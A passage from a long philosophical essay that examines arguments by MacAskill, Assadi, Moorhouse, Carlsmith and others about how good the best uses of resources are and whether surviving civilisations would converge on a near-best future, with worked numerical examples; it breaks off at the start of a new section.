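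The argument also depends on value continuing to grow with resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if value has a ceiling, a civilisation can make up for inefficiency with scale. For example, if filling every reachable galaxy with valorium would produce a million units of good, and filling them with ordinary happy lives would produce a thousand, then both futures are worth almost exactly 1 under the value function v(x) = 1 − e^(−x), where x is the number of units and the ceiling is 1.

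### A thousandfold test

MacAskill and Assadi also give a precise version of extremity of the best. It starts from the best-supported forecast of how efficiently future civilisations will use resources, assuming no near-term extinction. The *top uses* are those at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in the forecast. The *ordinary uses* are those that do some good but are less than 90% as efficient as the use at the forecast's 99.9th percentile. The claim is true if the average efficiency of the ordinary uses is less than a thousandth of that of the top uses.

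The test compares averages, so a small chance of a fairly good use can make the claim false. Suppose the forecast gives a 5% chance to valorium, with an efficiency of 1, and a 95% chance to uses with an efficiency of 0.0001. The claim is then true by a wide margin. But if one percentage point moves from the poor uses to something a fifth as good as valorium, the average for ordinary uses rises to about 0.002 and the claim becomes false, even though the forecast still gives a 94% chance to uses that produce almost nothing.

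### Possible uses and likely uses

MacAskill and Assadi accept that almost every possible arrangement of matter and energy is worthless, but they deny that we can infer much from this about likely arrangements. They therefore reject it as an argument that the best uses of resources are so good that all others hardly count. General Motors reliably produces working cars, even though almost every way of arranging matter fails to produce one.

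General Motors succeeds at making cars because it is trying to, but few people try to produce the most value per joule. So although the comparison defeats the argument, it doesn't show that the likely uses of resources are good. Whether they are depends on how closely what people want matches what matters. People want happiness, company, knowledge and beauty, which most theories of value count as good, so what they build will be far better than a random arrangement of atoms. But it could still be only a tenth, or only a ten-thousandth, as good as the best use of the same resources.

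Little else about the forecast is certain. Some uses of resources do harm, so efficiency can be negative. This rules out the standard forms of the most common heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more likely than under a bell curve. Efficiency also has a maximum, because a given amount of energy can support only a limited amount of computation. Both extremes are probably a little more likely than under a smooth curve, because some people will try to do as much good as possible and a few will try to do as much harm as possible.

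The claim that the best uses of resources are so good that all others hardly count can be false even if efficiency has a heavy-tailed distribution. We can see this by ignoring harmful uses and assuming that efficiency is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, up to a maximum that only one use in 10,000 would otherwise exceed. If each standard deviation multiplies efficiency by about 7, the top uses are about 260 times as efficient as the ordinary ones, and the claim is false. With a factor of 20, they are about 1,400 times as efficient, and the claim is true. Both distributions are heavy-tailed, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

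### What people report about their best experiences

If hedonism is true, the range of human experience might hint at how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. If five seconds of that bliss were literally worth ten years of ordinary life, it would be about 60 million times as good per second. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote both men but think they were probably exaggerating, and doubt that either would have died a decade early to repeat the experience.

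In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. To get numbers from a larger group, they ran a pilot survey in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences, rated each from 0 to 10 on a slider, and estimated how many times as intense the top experience was as the runner-up.

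The survey received 110 responses. After removing 13 likely bots and unusable or ambiguous answers, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy had 77 answers about pleasure and 77 about pain.

| Ratio of most intense to second most intense | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 2 |
| Middle half of answers | 1.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 5 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Highest answer kept | 99 | 50 |

They had already dropped six answers of 100 or more, which might have been figures of speech. They argue that if the top experience is twice as intense as the next, only about six steps of that size would span a hundredfold range. But the survey doesn't show that the lower steps are that large, and in many heavy-tailed distributions the biggest gap tends to be between first and second place.

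The answers are also not very reliable. On the slider, the median ratings were 9.6 for the most intense pleasure and 8.5 for the second most intense, a ratio of only 1.1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people give extreme experiences similar ratings because they run out of room at the top of the scale. That may be right, but people who exaggerate when asked for a ratio would produce the same pattern. Even among the 77 usable answers on each topic, 12 people rated their second most intense pain above their most intense one, and 13 did so for pleasure.

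Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people whose experiences followed either a bell curve or a lognormal distribution. The ratios from the lognormal simulation looked more like the survey's. But before comparing them, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, which removes how large the ratios originally were. On that scale the highest answer about pleasure, 99, becomes 1 and the median answer becomes about 0.01, so a few extreme answers determine most of the curve's shape.

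Some other evidence, mostly about pain, also supports a wide range. The creator of an index of insect stings, who tested them on himself, judged ten honey bee stings equal to one harvester ant sting, and ten harvester ant stings equal to one bullet ant sting. The Qualia Research Institute's *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* combined evidence from pain scales with the pilot survey and personal accounts of extreme states. The institute, where Gómez-Emilsson works, also paid for the survey.

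Even if the hundredfold hypothesis is true, it does little to support extremity of the best. The hypothesis compares the most intense experiences with the mildest, while the thousandfold test compares the best uses with the average of the others. Suppose the mildest pleasure has an intensity of 1, an average one 40 and the greatest 100. The greatest is then 100 times as intense as the mildest, but only 2.5 times as intense as the average.

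### Does feeling grow more slowly than its causes?

Research on perception suggests a narrower range. In an example from RIT's *Weber's Law*, the smallest increase a person can notice is 0.2 kg when holding a 2 kg weight and 0.5 kg when holding a 5 kg weight. The smallest noticeable increase is a constant fraction of the starting weight, here a tenth. If each noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus (the Weber–Fechner law). With steps of a tenth, making the weight a thousand times heavier adds only about 72 steps.

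Emotions may work in a similar way. Berkovich and Meiran (2024), in *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber's Law*, modelled how people arrive at reports of their feelings. Pleasant feelings followed Weber's law only when the question was about positive feeling, and unpleasant feelings only when it was about negative feeling. They conclude that the law holds for both kinds of feeling if you ask about them directly. Their participants were all undergraduates without depression.

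MacAskill and Assadi count this sort of finding as evidence against heavy tails, but they explain how it could be compatible with them. The logarithmic law might hold within each kind of experience while some kinds are vastly better than others. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, which may still be orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy add that an increase in pain too small to notice might still make the pain worse.

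Another reason not to rely on the law here is that extremity of the best is about value per unit of resources. The law narrows the range of human feeling, but it could widen the range of value per unit, because if feeling grows slowly with resources, concentrating them in a few minds is very wasteful. Suppose a mind that receives x units of resources gets ln(1 + x) units of pleasure. One mind with 1,000 units gets 6.9, while a thousand minds with one unit each get 693 in total, a hundred times as much from the same resources.

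The amount of resources each use requires also matters. In the earlier example of descendants who insist on staying biological, the thousandfold loss comes entirely from the extra resources their bodies need, not from any difference in the intensity of their experiences. But if nearly everyone switched to digital minds, which need fewer resources, ordinary uses would need fewer too, and this difference would disappear.

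### Ten very good years

Another approach is to ask what people would give up for the best possible experience. MacAskill and Assadi describe two choices, both involving a guaranteed ten years in which every moment is as good as the best experiences of your life.

In one choice, the alternative is a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten neutral years, in which you would on average be indifferent between living and being unconscious. In the other, the alternative is three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years.

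MacAskill and Assadi think that in both cases the guarantee is better, or at least not clearly worse. If it is better, the best possible experience is less than about a thousand times as good as the best human ones. The three-day version is more useful, since people might refuse the gamble simply because they dislike risk. MacAskill and Assadi also found in informal polls that people generally wouldn't accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experience, though this could be simply because they don't want to die.

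These preferences are only weak evidence against extremity of the best, because we may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. The choices also compare that experience with the best moments of your life, which may be much better than an ordinary use of resources in the future. If the best possible experience is 200 times as good as those moments, you should take the guarantee in both choices. But if those moments are ten times as good as the average ordinary use, the best experience is 2,000 times as good as that average, and extremity of the best could still be true.

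### Minds unlike ours

All of this evidence comes from humans, who didn't evolve to feel as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi observe that it is much easier to cause a person terrible pain than rapturous joy. They suggest this is because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, by being killed, but can't improve them by a comparable amount in that time. Minds with a different history might have joys as intense as our worst pains, or far more intense.

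So the best human experiences may be a poor guide to the best possible ones. But if future people can redesign their own feelings, ordinary life might also become many times better than ours, and the gap between ordinary experiences and the best ones could be narrower than it is for humans today.

Other theories of wellbeing are even harder to test. Suppose wellbeing consists in getting what you want, and we create a being that wants a wonderful life far more strongly than anyone now wants anything. Whether it gains far more than we do when it gets that life depends on how to compare the strength of desires between different minds. An objective-list theorist might ask whether the deepest appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times better than an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset, and it isn't clear what evidence could answer that. MacAskill and Assadi end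 up agnostic about extremity of the best, which seems right.

### Half as good or a thousandth as good

Moorhouse and MacAskill sound more confident in *No Easy Eutopia*, published five months earlier. They say that value per unit of resources is probably so fat-tailed that even a universe full of free and happy people would fall far short of a mostly-great future. They note that wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes all have fat tails.

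The two positions are consistent, because *No Easy Eutopia* needs only a much smaller gap between the best uses of resources and the rest. On a linear view, a future in which every galaxy is in use is mostly great only if the average use is at least half as efficient as the best. If ordinary uses are a tenth as efficient as the best, a civilisation devoted to them gets a future worth 0.1. That is low enough to show that good futures are hard to reach, but a hundred times too high for extremity of the best. If ordinary uses were anywhere between a thousandth and half as efficient as the best, *No Easy Eutopia* would be right and this argument for an all-or-nothing future would fail.

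The essays do disagree about one of the supporting arguments. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill support their claim by saying that the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially no value. The General Motors example is meant to block this inference. The inference has a little more force in *No Easy Eutopia*, which assumes that people make no special effort to find the best uses, but even such people don't choose at random.

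### Averaging over what nobody knows

With so much uncertainty, a forecast has to combine several possibilities, and MacAskill and Assadi argue that this alone counts against the all-or-nothing view. Suppose you give 50% credence to a two-humped distribution with nothing between 0.1 and 0.9, and 50% to one that spreads probability evenly from 0 to 1. Your overall forecast then puts 40% of the probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Even with 80% credence in the two-humped distribution, 16% would lie in that range.

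*No Easy Eutopia* argues that if you are merely unsure whether the distribution of efficiency has a fat tail, your expected distribution has one. This is because a thin-tailed distribution adds almost nothing far out in the tail, so averaging it with a fat-tailed one still leaves a fat tail. The argument is compatible with uncertainty filling in the gap between two humps, since a two-humped distribution adds almost nothing in the middle and the average keeps whatever the other distribution puts there.

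A modest doubt about whether the future is all or nothing is enough to undermine the strict version of maxipok. On the illustrative figures used earlier, that version fails if any action can raise the expected value of the future by more than about 0.0001 by improving the futures in which we survive. If there is a 10% chance that the future isn't all or nothing, and some action would add 0.01 in that case, the action adds 0.001 in expectation, which is ten times the limit.

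MacAskill and Assadi consider the serious reply that the two-humped theories might count for more because more is at stake if they are true. Suppose you have 80% credence in a moderate theory, on which the best use is 10 times as good as an ordinary one, and 20% credence in an extreme theory, on which it is 1,000 times as good. If both theories agree on the value of an ordinary use, the best use is on average 208 times as good, almost entirely because of the extreme theory. If they agree instead on the value of the best use, that value is only about 12 times the average value of an ordinary use. So the reply depends on how we compare value across theories, and there is no agreed way to do that.

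MacAskill and Assadi give a similar reply to the view that surviving civilisations would naturally converge on the best future only if there are objective moral truths, and that much less is at stake if there are none. They argue that such truths wouldn't guarantee convergence, because people who expected a moral argument to change their minds could commit their resources in advance or make sure they never heard it.

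In the example of the moderate and extreme theories, the average can't reach 1,000 unless you are certain of the extreme one. To make extremity of the best true on average, you need to add still more extreme theories, and then it is hard to stop. Suppose each new theory makes the best use a hundred times better than the theory before it did, and you find it a tenth as likely:

| Best use compared with an ordinary one | Credence | Contribution to the average |
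|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 0.09 | 90 |
| 100,000 times | 0.009 | 900 |
| 10 million times | 0.0009 | 9,000 |

Each theory contributes ten times as much as the one above it, so the average grows without limit, like the expected prize in the St Petersburg game. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that these ways of comparing theories give too much weight to theories with an extreme upside.

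Physical limits don't solve the problem. They restrict how much computation a joule can support, but not how much better the best use might be than an ordinary one under some theory. The average stays finite if your credence falls by more than a factor of a hundred at each step, but MacAskill and Assadi think we know too little about these questions to be that confident.

Their objection is a good one, but it also causes trouble for *No Easy Eutopia*. In that essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that theories without a ceiling on value should usually dominate choices between good futures, because more is at stake on those theories. If high stakes can give a theory extra influence there, we need an explanation of why they can't also give extra influence to extremity of the best, and to the still more extreme theories after it.

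## Would a surviving civilisation find its way to a near-best future?

People often hit a narrow target because they aim at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make this point in *Convergence and Compromise*, using aeroplanes as an example. In their previous essay, they argued that few futures come close to the best if nobody makes a serious effort to bring them about. Our descendants could still reach such a future, because they might make that effort.

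For a civilisation to reach a near-best future without any bargaining, most people with power would have to arrive at a correct view of what is good and care enough to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that many people would probably also need to want what philosophers call the good *de dicto*, which means wanting to do whatever is best, even if it differs from what they now believe is best. Someone with this attitude who helps the poor would change course on learning that something else was better, while someone who simply wants to help the poor might not. Their reason is that people who never revise their causes would bring about one of the few near-best futures only by luck.

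### A wide basin of attraction

Bostrom's remark that many good civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track" assumes that this effort would come naturally. *Beyond Existential Risk* interprets the idea as a threshold, where any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90% of it. The paper compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that pass close enough while the rest escape. If civilisations behave like this, the future will achieve either very little of the possible value or most of it.

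MacAskill and Assadi test the idea by imagining an immortal dictator who holds all the power in the world, so that the future depends only on what the dictator wants. MacAskill reports that a surprising number of people think such a world would still have a good chance of becoming near-best, including some who doubt that there are objective moral truths. MacAskill and Assadi find this very implausible, because the dictator might learn what is good and not care. Even if learning what is good automatically made people want it, the dictator could refuse to learn, to keep their existing aims.

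A defender could reply that the basin includes free societies but not dictatorships. That may be true, but then a civilisation has to avoid dictatorship as well as survive. To claim that nearly every surviving civilisation reaches a near-best future, the defender needs some reason to expect powerful people in general to become wiser and better.

### Moral progress so far

Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery and extended rights to women, and most governments that aren't democratic now claim to be. The World Values Survey finds that as countries industrialise, their people tend to move from traditional values to secular ones, and later from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. If these changes happened because people became wiser and better educated, they might continue.

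Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that we judge history by values that the same history produced, so it would look like progress to us wherever it had led. They borrow an image from Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand along a beach at sunset and each sees the glitter on the water form a line pointing straight at them.

Past changes in values may also have depended on circumstances that could have been different or may not last. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. Liberal values may have spread because they suit economies that depend on human labour, in which case they could lose their advantage once machines do the work. Or countries may have grown alike because conformity makes trade easier and war less likely. Values may not even be converging. A study by Jackson and Medvedev found that Western countries and the rest of the world moved apart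 over 40 years on questions such as divorce and homosexuality, though Moorhouse and MacAskill, who cite it, say they haven't vetted it.

Some moral views also imply that much has got worse. A total utilitarian might regret that Americans stopped having large families, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. The same utilitarian would count factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900, as a step backwards.

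Past moral progress usually happened because wronged groups campaigned for themselves, as women, workers and enslaved people did. Chickens can't do that, and neither can people who never come to exist or digital minds designed to be content. So even someone who thinks this progress was real should worry that it won't extend to some of the questions where a rich civilisation could lose the most.

Today's agreement on moral matters is also shallower than it looks. Much of it concerns health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose, and some of it comes from pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the federal government, said he had received a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

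People have done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close together now may end up far apart after much more of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. In this model, reflecting ten thousand times as long would leave them, on average, a hundred times as far apart.

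The model assumes that nothing pulls the walkers in any direction. If views lie along a line and each step of reflection also closes 1% of the gap between a person's view and the truth, people end up about seven steps from the truth on average, however long they reflect. Without that pull, they would typically be a hundred steps from where they began after 10,000 steps. The outcome therefore depends on whether anything attracts reflective people to the same place, and the model doesn't show that long reflection drives them apart.

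### Better advice

Perhaps people disagree about ethics because it is too hard for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bostrom's suggestion that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, only just able to do philosophy at all. Superintelligent advisers could do much better. They could settle the factual disputes behind many moral ones, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and point out plain mistakes in reasoning. People might even run billions of simulations of themselves, each reflecting for millions of years from a different starting point.

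Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to happen and think it would help. But two people with good advice may still have different starting intuitions and different ideas of what counts as good reflection, so they could end up disagreeing without either having made a mistake.

People may not want that sort of advice anyway. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. An environmentalist or a religious believer might likewise ask for reflection that takes their central beliefs for granted. Most people would buy their partner a birthday present even if they strongly suspected that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer see any reason to favour their partner over a stranger. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would see no sense in idealised reflection, expect it to confirm what they already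 think, or find their ideally reflective self alien and undesirable.

The advisers might not be able to persuade you in an afternoon of conclusions you would accept after a million years of thought, even if they explained each step. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

This reply is partly a prediction about people who grew up without such advisers. Children who had them from birth might defer to them as readily as we defer to doctors. Whether that would be good depends on who trained the advisers.

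### More money than anyone can enjoy

A more ingenious argument for optimism relies on wealth instead of wisdom. Economists can write a person's preferences as U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what the person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. Each extra dollar they spend on themselves brings less satisfaction than the one before, so f flattens out. But g is close to a straight line, because there is always someone else to help and so each extra dollar spent on doing good matters about as much as the last. A person with these preferences spends everything on themselves when poor, but nearly everything on others once they are rich enough.

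For example, suppose a person who spends x dollars on themselves gets 1/x units of satisfaction from spending another, and always gets one millionth of a unit from a dollar spent on doing good. They spend their first million dollars on themselves and give away the rest. With $2 million they give away half, and with $1 billion they give away 99.9%. Someone who cares a tenth as much about doing good would keep $10 million and still give away 99% of $1 billion. Future people may be millions of times richer than we are, so on this argument even those with a faint wish to do good would eventually spend almost all their resources on it.

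Today's billionaires don't behave like this. Moorhouse and MacAskill put their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. (The figure for giving is itself an estimate. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth.)

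The 6% figure understates billionaires' generosity, because they probably reinvest most of their income. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that giving makes up between 20% and 50% of what billionaires spend. This share is a fairer test of the argument, since nobody has yet decided the final use of money still invested. Even so, it is far below 99%, and Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the evidence as weak.

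In their better objection, they agree that very rich people will devote most of their resources to whichever wants are slowest to satiate, but argue that those wants needn't be moral. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies as people now collect stamps, or build ever more shrines to themselves. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds wants that are limited in each person but unlimited in a group. A person who wants to be the richest in the world can stop once they succeed, but if many people want it, each has to keep gaining wealth to stay ahead of the others.

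Moral wants that never satiate can also be mistaken. A believer might build endless temples to a god who doesn't exist.

If the value a person gets from each of two goals rises in proportion to spending, they will put all their remaining money into the one that gives them more per dollar. A weak wish to do good is therefore enough to direct most of their resources only if they have no stronger want that is also unlimited. If the donor in the example got even slightly more than one millionth of a unit from each dollar spent on collecting galaxies, they would spend their first million or so on themselves, all the rest on galaxies, and nothing on doing good. The immortal dictator could satisfy every ordinary appetite on the first day, so the use of nearly all the resources within reach would depend on which of the dictator's remaining wants was strongest.

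### Patience

Values might also improve because people with good values gain resources faster. Most people would rather consume now than later, but someone who cares about everyone, including people not yet born, has more reason to save.

Suppose patient people own 1% of the world's wealth and reinvest their whole return of 5% a year, while everyone else consumes part of theirs and grows only 3% richer a year. The patient people would own about 6% of the total after a century and over 99% after five centuries, without persuading anyone or taking anything by force. They might also try to influence the future by having more children.

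Natural selection needn't work against altruists. Anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has a motive to survive and gather resources first. A patient altruist and a patient egoist might therefore behave in much the same way for a very long time.

But that also means the process selects for patience rather than kindness. A miser who wants to live forever and a sect with a thousand-year plan save as diligently as a philanthropist. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that it might even be correct to care less about later times, in which case the process would select for a mistaken view. The process may also be too slow. If people settle the most important questions within a century, the patient minority in the example will own only about 6% of the world by then.

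### With moral truths and without them

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue more generally, without relying on economics, that neither moral realism nor antirealism gives us good reason to expect most people to converge on the right values and act on them. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and antirealists deny this.

If moral realism is true, people who reason well are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs. But the truth may not resemble what people already want, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most people to find it weird, even alien. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate by themselves. If they don't, a whole society could come to believe the truth and carry on as before, as many people do who think they ought to give more to charity. If they do, people who like their present aims could avoid learning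 the truth, as the dictator might.

Avoiding the truth is harder than this suggests. People would have to know which arguments to avoid without having heard them, and keep their children from hearing them too. An immortal dictator could probably manage it, but an open society with new generations and a free press might not. The possibility that people would learn the truth and not care is more worrying, because it wouldn't require censorship.

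If antirealism is true, there is no moral truth to discover, and a future is good by the standard of someone's values. On a simple version of this view, an outcome is better if you prefer it. People prefer different things, so the future can't match what everyone wants. On a more sophisticated version, an outcome is better if you would prefer it after ideal reflection. People could then agree if reflection led them all to the same preferences, but Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why it would.

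They illustrate this with two people who have both become classical utilitarians but still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences have the most of it, and which sizes and kinds of brain produce those experiences most efficiently. If the best uses of resources are much better than the rest, a small disagreement on any of these points could make each person's ideal future nearly worthless to the other. If there were ten such questions and two people had an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each, they would have about an 11% chance of agreeing on all ten. People must also choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far from their present values they are willing to go.

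One reply is that everyone is drawn to some experiences and repelled by others, so reflection could start from those reactions. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that people already value some experiences they find unpleasant, such as hard exercise and sad films. Another reply is that after reflection you might want other people to get what they want, so that their success would count as yours. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

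People could also converge without any moral truth to guide them. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately because they faced similar physical problems, and social creatures that reflect may likewise arrive at similar rules. This is plausible for rules of cooperation, since a society that wants as many cathedrals as possible and one that wants as many gardens as possible would both benefit from forbidding theft and keeping promises. But they would still disagree about what to do with a galaxy, and on a linear view most of the value depends on how galaxies are used.

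Many people think humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. *Convergence and Compromise* argues against this intermediate view. If very few futures are near-best, shared human nature is too vague to guide everyone to one of them. Something about the world itself would have to do so, such as much better arguments for one view, or a quality in good experiences that makes anyone who has them recognise their value. Those things could guide aliens too. Broad convergence and almost no convergence are therefore both more likely than convergence among humans alone.

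Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if there were hardly any convergence, it would not follow that everyone should simply grab as much power as they can. Suppose you have a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you had all of it. Increasing your power a hundredfold over a lifetime might add about a millionth of that value. If there is instead broad convergence, and the average surviving future is worth a tenth as much as the best one, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also add a millionth. They think a devoted person could do better than that. The comparison assumes that the best future is worth as much to you without convergence as with it. MacAskill thinks he would care less about cosmic stakes without convergence, which would strengthen the case against seeking power.

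### Pooling evidence and reflecting together

One reply to *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a different reason to expect agreement. People who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, are all unsure which moral theory is correct, so they can share what they know and adjust their confidence in each theory. According to some theorems, rational people who do this should end up agreeing, and they would then presumably build similar futures. This wouldn't work for someone devoted to chickens and someone devoted to cows, since no information would settle their dispute.

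However, these theorems assume that everyone starts with the same prior probabilities, and moral disagreements are often about those priors. Suppose one person gives hedonism odds of nine to one in favour, and another gives it nine to one against. They share evidence that is three times as likely if hedonism is true. Their credences in hedonism rise to 96% and 25%. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely, both would end up above 99%. Strong enough evidence would therefore overcome different priors, but whether ethics offers such evidence is close to what realists and antirealists disagree about.

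Everyone could also agree on the same mistaken moral theory. Surviving civilisations would then closely resemble one another, and all would fall short. The distribution of value across possible futures could still have two sharp peaks, with the upper one at, say, 0.05 of the best feasible value. If nothing could correct the mistake, preventing extinction might still be the best thing anyone could do, but it wouldn't lead to a near-best future.

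Others hope for a single comprehensive process of reflection, like the long period of reflection that Ord recommends or the reflective governance that *Beyond Maxipok* calls for. On this view, resources used according to the conclusions of such a process could do nearly as much good as possible, and the rest would achieve almost nothing. The value of the future would then depend almost entirely on whether the process happens and what share of resources is used according to its conclusions.

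Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that survivors set up such a process, that they would use 40% of resources according to its conclusions, and that it has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer. On a linear view, and ignoring any value from the remaining resources, the average surviving future is worth 0.06.

The 50% is the hardest of these figures to defend. Someone has to decide who takes part in the process, which intuitions to trust and when to stop. If different procedures lead to different answers, choosing a procedure amounts to choosing the answer, so the disagreement remains. If there is a truth that good procedures tend to find, the process is extremely valuable, because it gives people time to find that truth before anyone commits the galaxies to something else. Even then, the process doesn't make people want to act on what they find.

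### When nobody aims at the outcome

People sometimes produce good results without trying to. Few people have ever tried to make the whole world rich, yet people trading in their own interest have made it far richer. *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether people could reach a near-best future in the same way, by each seeking what is best for themselves.

Self-interest might lead a civilisation to a near-best future if only wellbeing matters, and if good experiences have a quality that anyone who has them can recognise. Self-interested people would then gradually find the best experiences. But the best ones might be so alien that you couldn't have them and remain yourself, just as a bat couldn't know what human life is like without ceasing to be a bat. Self-interest also gives people little reason to create the trillions of extra happy lives that some theories require, or to treat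 their digital servants well.

Competition is another process that nobody steers. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but an acre of crops supported more people than an acre of forage, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, without anyone having decided that this should happen.

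The same could happen to minds. If people can copy and modify digital workers, competition will favour whichever versions work best, and these might lose anything that doesn't help them work. In an extreme case, which Assadi takes from Bostrom, they are no longer conscious. Competition can also change what people want, so a civilisation that later gets the chance to choose its future may base its choice on values that competition has already altered.

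Recent history may make us underestimate how likely competition is to eliminate wasteful practices. Rich societies can sustain these practices, and technology changes so quickly that competition rarely has time to remove them. Neither condition has to last. If growth stops and population catches up with resources, people may again have little to spare for anything except survival.

Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that win competitions but that nobody wants. Separate powers could agree to restrain themselves, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s when they drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one place each day. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when none of these happens, its probability is at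 least the chance that none of them happens. For example, if there is a 50% chance that no world government forms, a 50% chance that coordination then fails, and a 40% chance that defence then has no strong advantage, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 10%. Assadi doesn't endorse any figure, and he leaves open whether such a future would be bad.

Artificial general intelligence might let a civilisation settle its future deliberately. Values now drift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems could use error correction and backups to preserve a set of goals indefinitely, whether or not those goals were well chosen.

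Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) separates two problems that people often confuse. One is competition that leaves everyone worse off. For example, rival groups racing to settle space might burn up most of the resources they were racing for, though all of them would prefer to go slower. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this problem, because everyone involved wants an agreement.

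Other contests favour bad values even when nobody is making a mistake. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to expand and consume as fast as possible. They would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A civilisation that wants to fill the galaxy with happy people can't match their speed without destroying what it wants to fill. It can't make a deal with them either, since they like things as they are.

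The disadvantage may be small. A civilisation with good values could race as hard as the locusts and start building only when there was nothing left to claim. Its probes would have to carry instructions for what to do after the race, but these might slow the probes by only one part in a trillion, leaving them a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go, so tiny differences in speed couldn't add up indefinitely. This assumes that settlers can defend what they have claimed. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought this about 80% likely, and so guessed that leaving locusts unchecked would lose around 20% of the expected value. Carlsmith is less sure that anyone can be confident about warfare in space.

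Carlsmith also doubts that a locust world would be worthless. Locusts have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent, and any mind that can model itself and the world might be conscious. He still thinks that unlimited competition could plausibly be terrible, and that the best futures probably require limits on it. Those limits could include bans on creating certain kinds of agent and controls on reproduction or the settlement of space. But an authority strong enough to enforce them everywhere would look much like the immortal dictator, so limiting competition this way raises the risk that one badly motivated ruler will control the future.

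### The estimate of 5 to 10 per cent

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at less than 1% of what it could be. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that he raised this to around 10% after encountering some of the arguments in their essay, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying them more closely.

MacAskill still considers widespread convergence pretty unlikely, but he became more hopeful because a minority with the right values might be enough if it could trade with everyone else. He thinks this possibility lifts the expected value "comfortably above 1%", setting aside futures with vast amounts of suffering. But he sees serious obstacles to such trade. For example, rich groups with unlimited wants may have little to offer each other.

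An average this low limits how many surviving futures can be good. If no future is worth less than extinction and the average is 0.1, at most one in five can be worth 0.5 or more, and at most one in nine can be near-best. With an average of 0.05, the limits are one in ten and one in eighteen. On MacAskill's figures, then, most civilisations that survive would not reach a mostly-great future.

By the same arithmetic, anyone who gives a surviving civilisation even a 30% chance of reaching a near-best future, by whatever route, has to put the average at 0.27 or more. To put it at 0.1 or below, you have to be at least 89% sure that the civilisation won't get there. Moorhouse and MacAskill give good reasons to reject the usual arguments for optimism, but the weakness of those arguments isn't strong evidence against convergence. Someone who thinks it fairly likely that good arguments lead reflective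 people to the same conclusions, and that people act on those conclusions, could reasonably put the average several times higher.

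## Can a surviving future be mixed, or worse than extinction?

Surviving futures might have an average value of 0.1 because one in ten is superb and the rest are worthless, which would fit the all-or-nothing view. But the average would be the same if every surviving future used a tenth of its resources superbly and wasted the rest.

### Sharing out the galaxies

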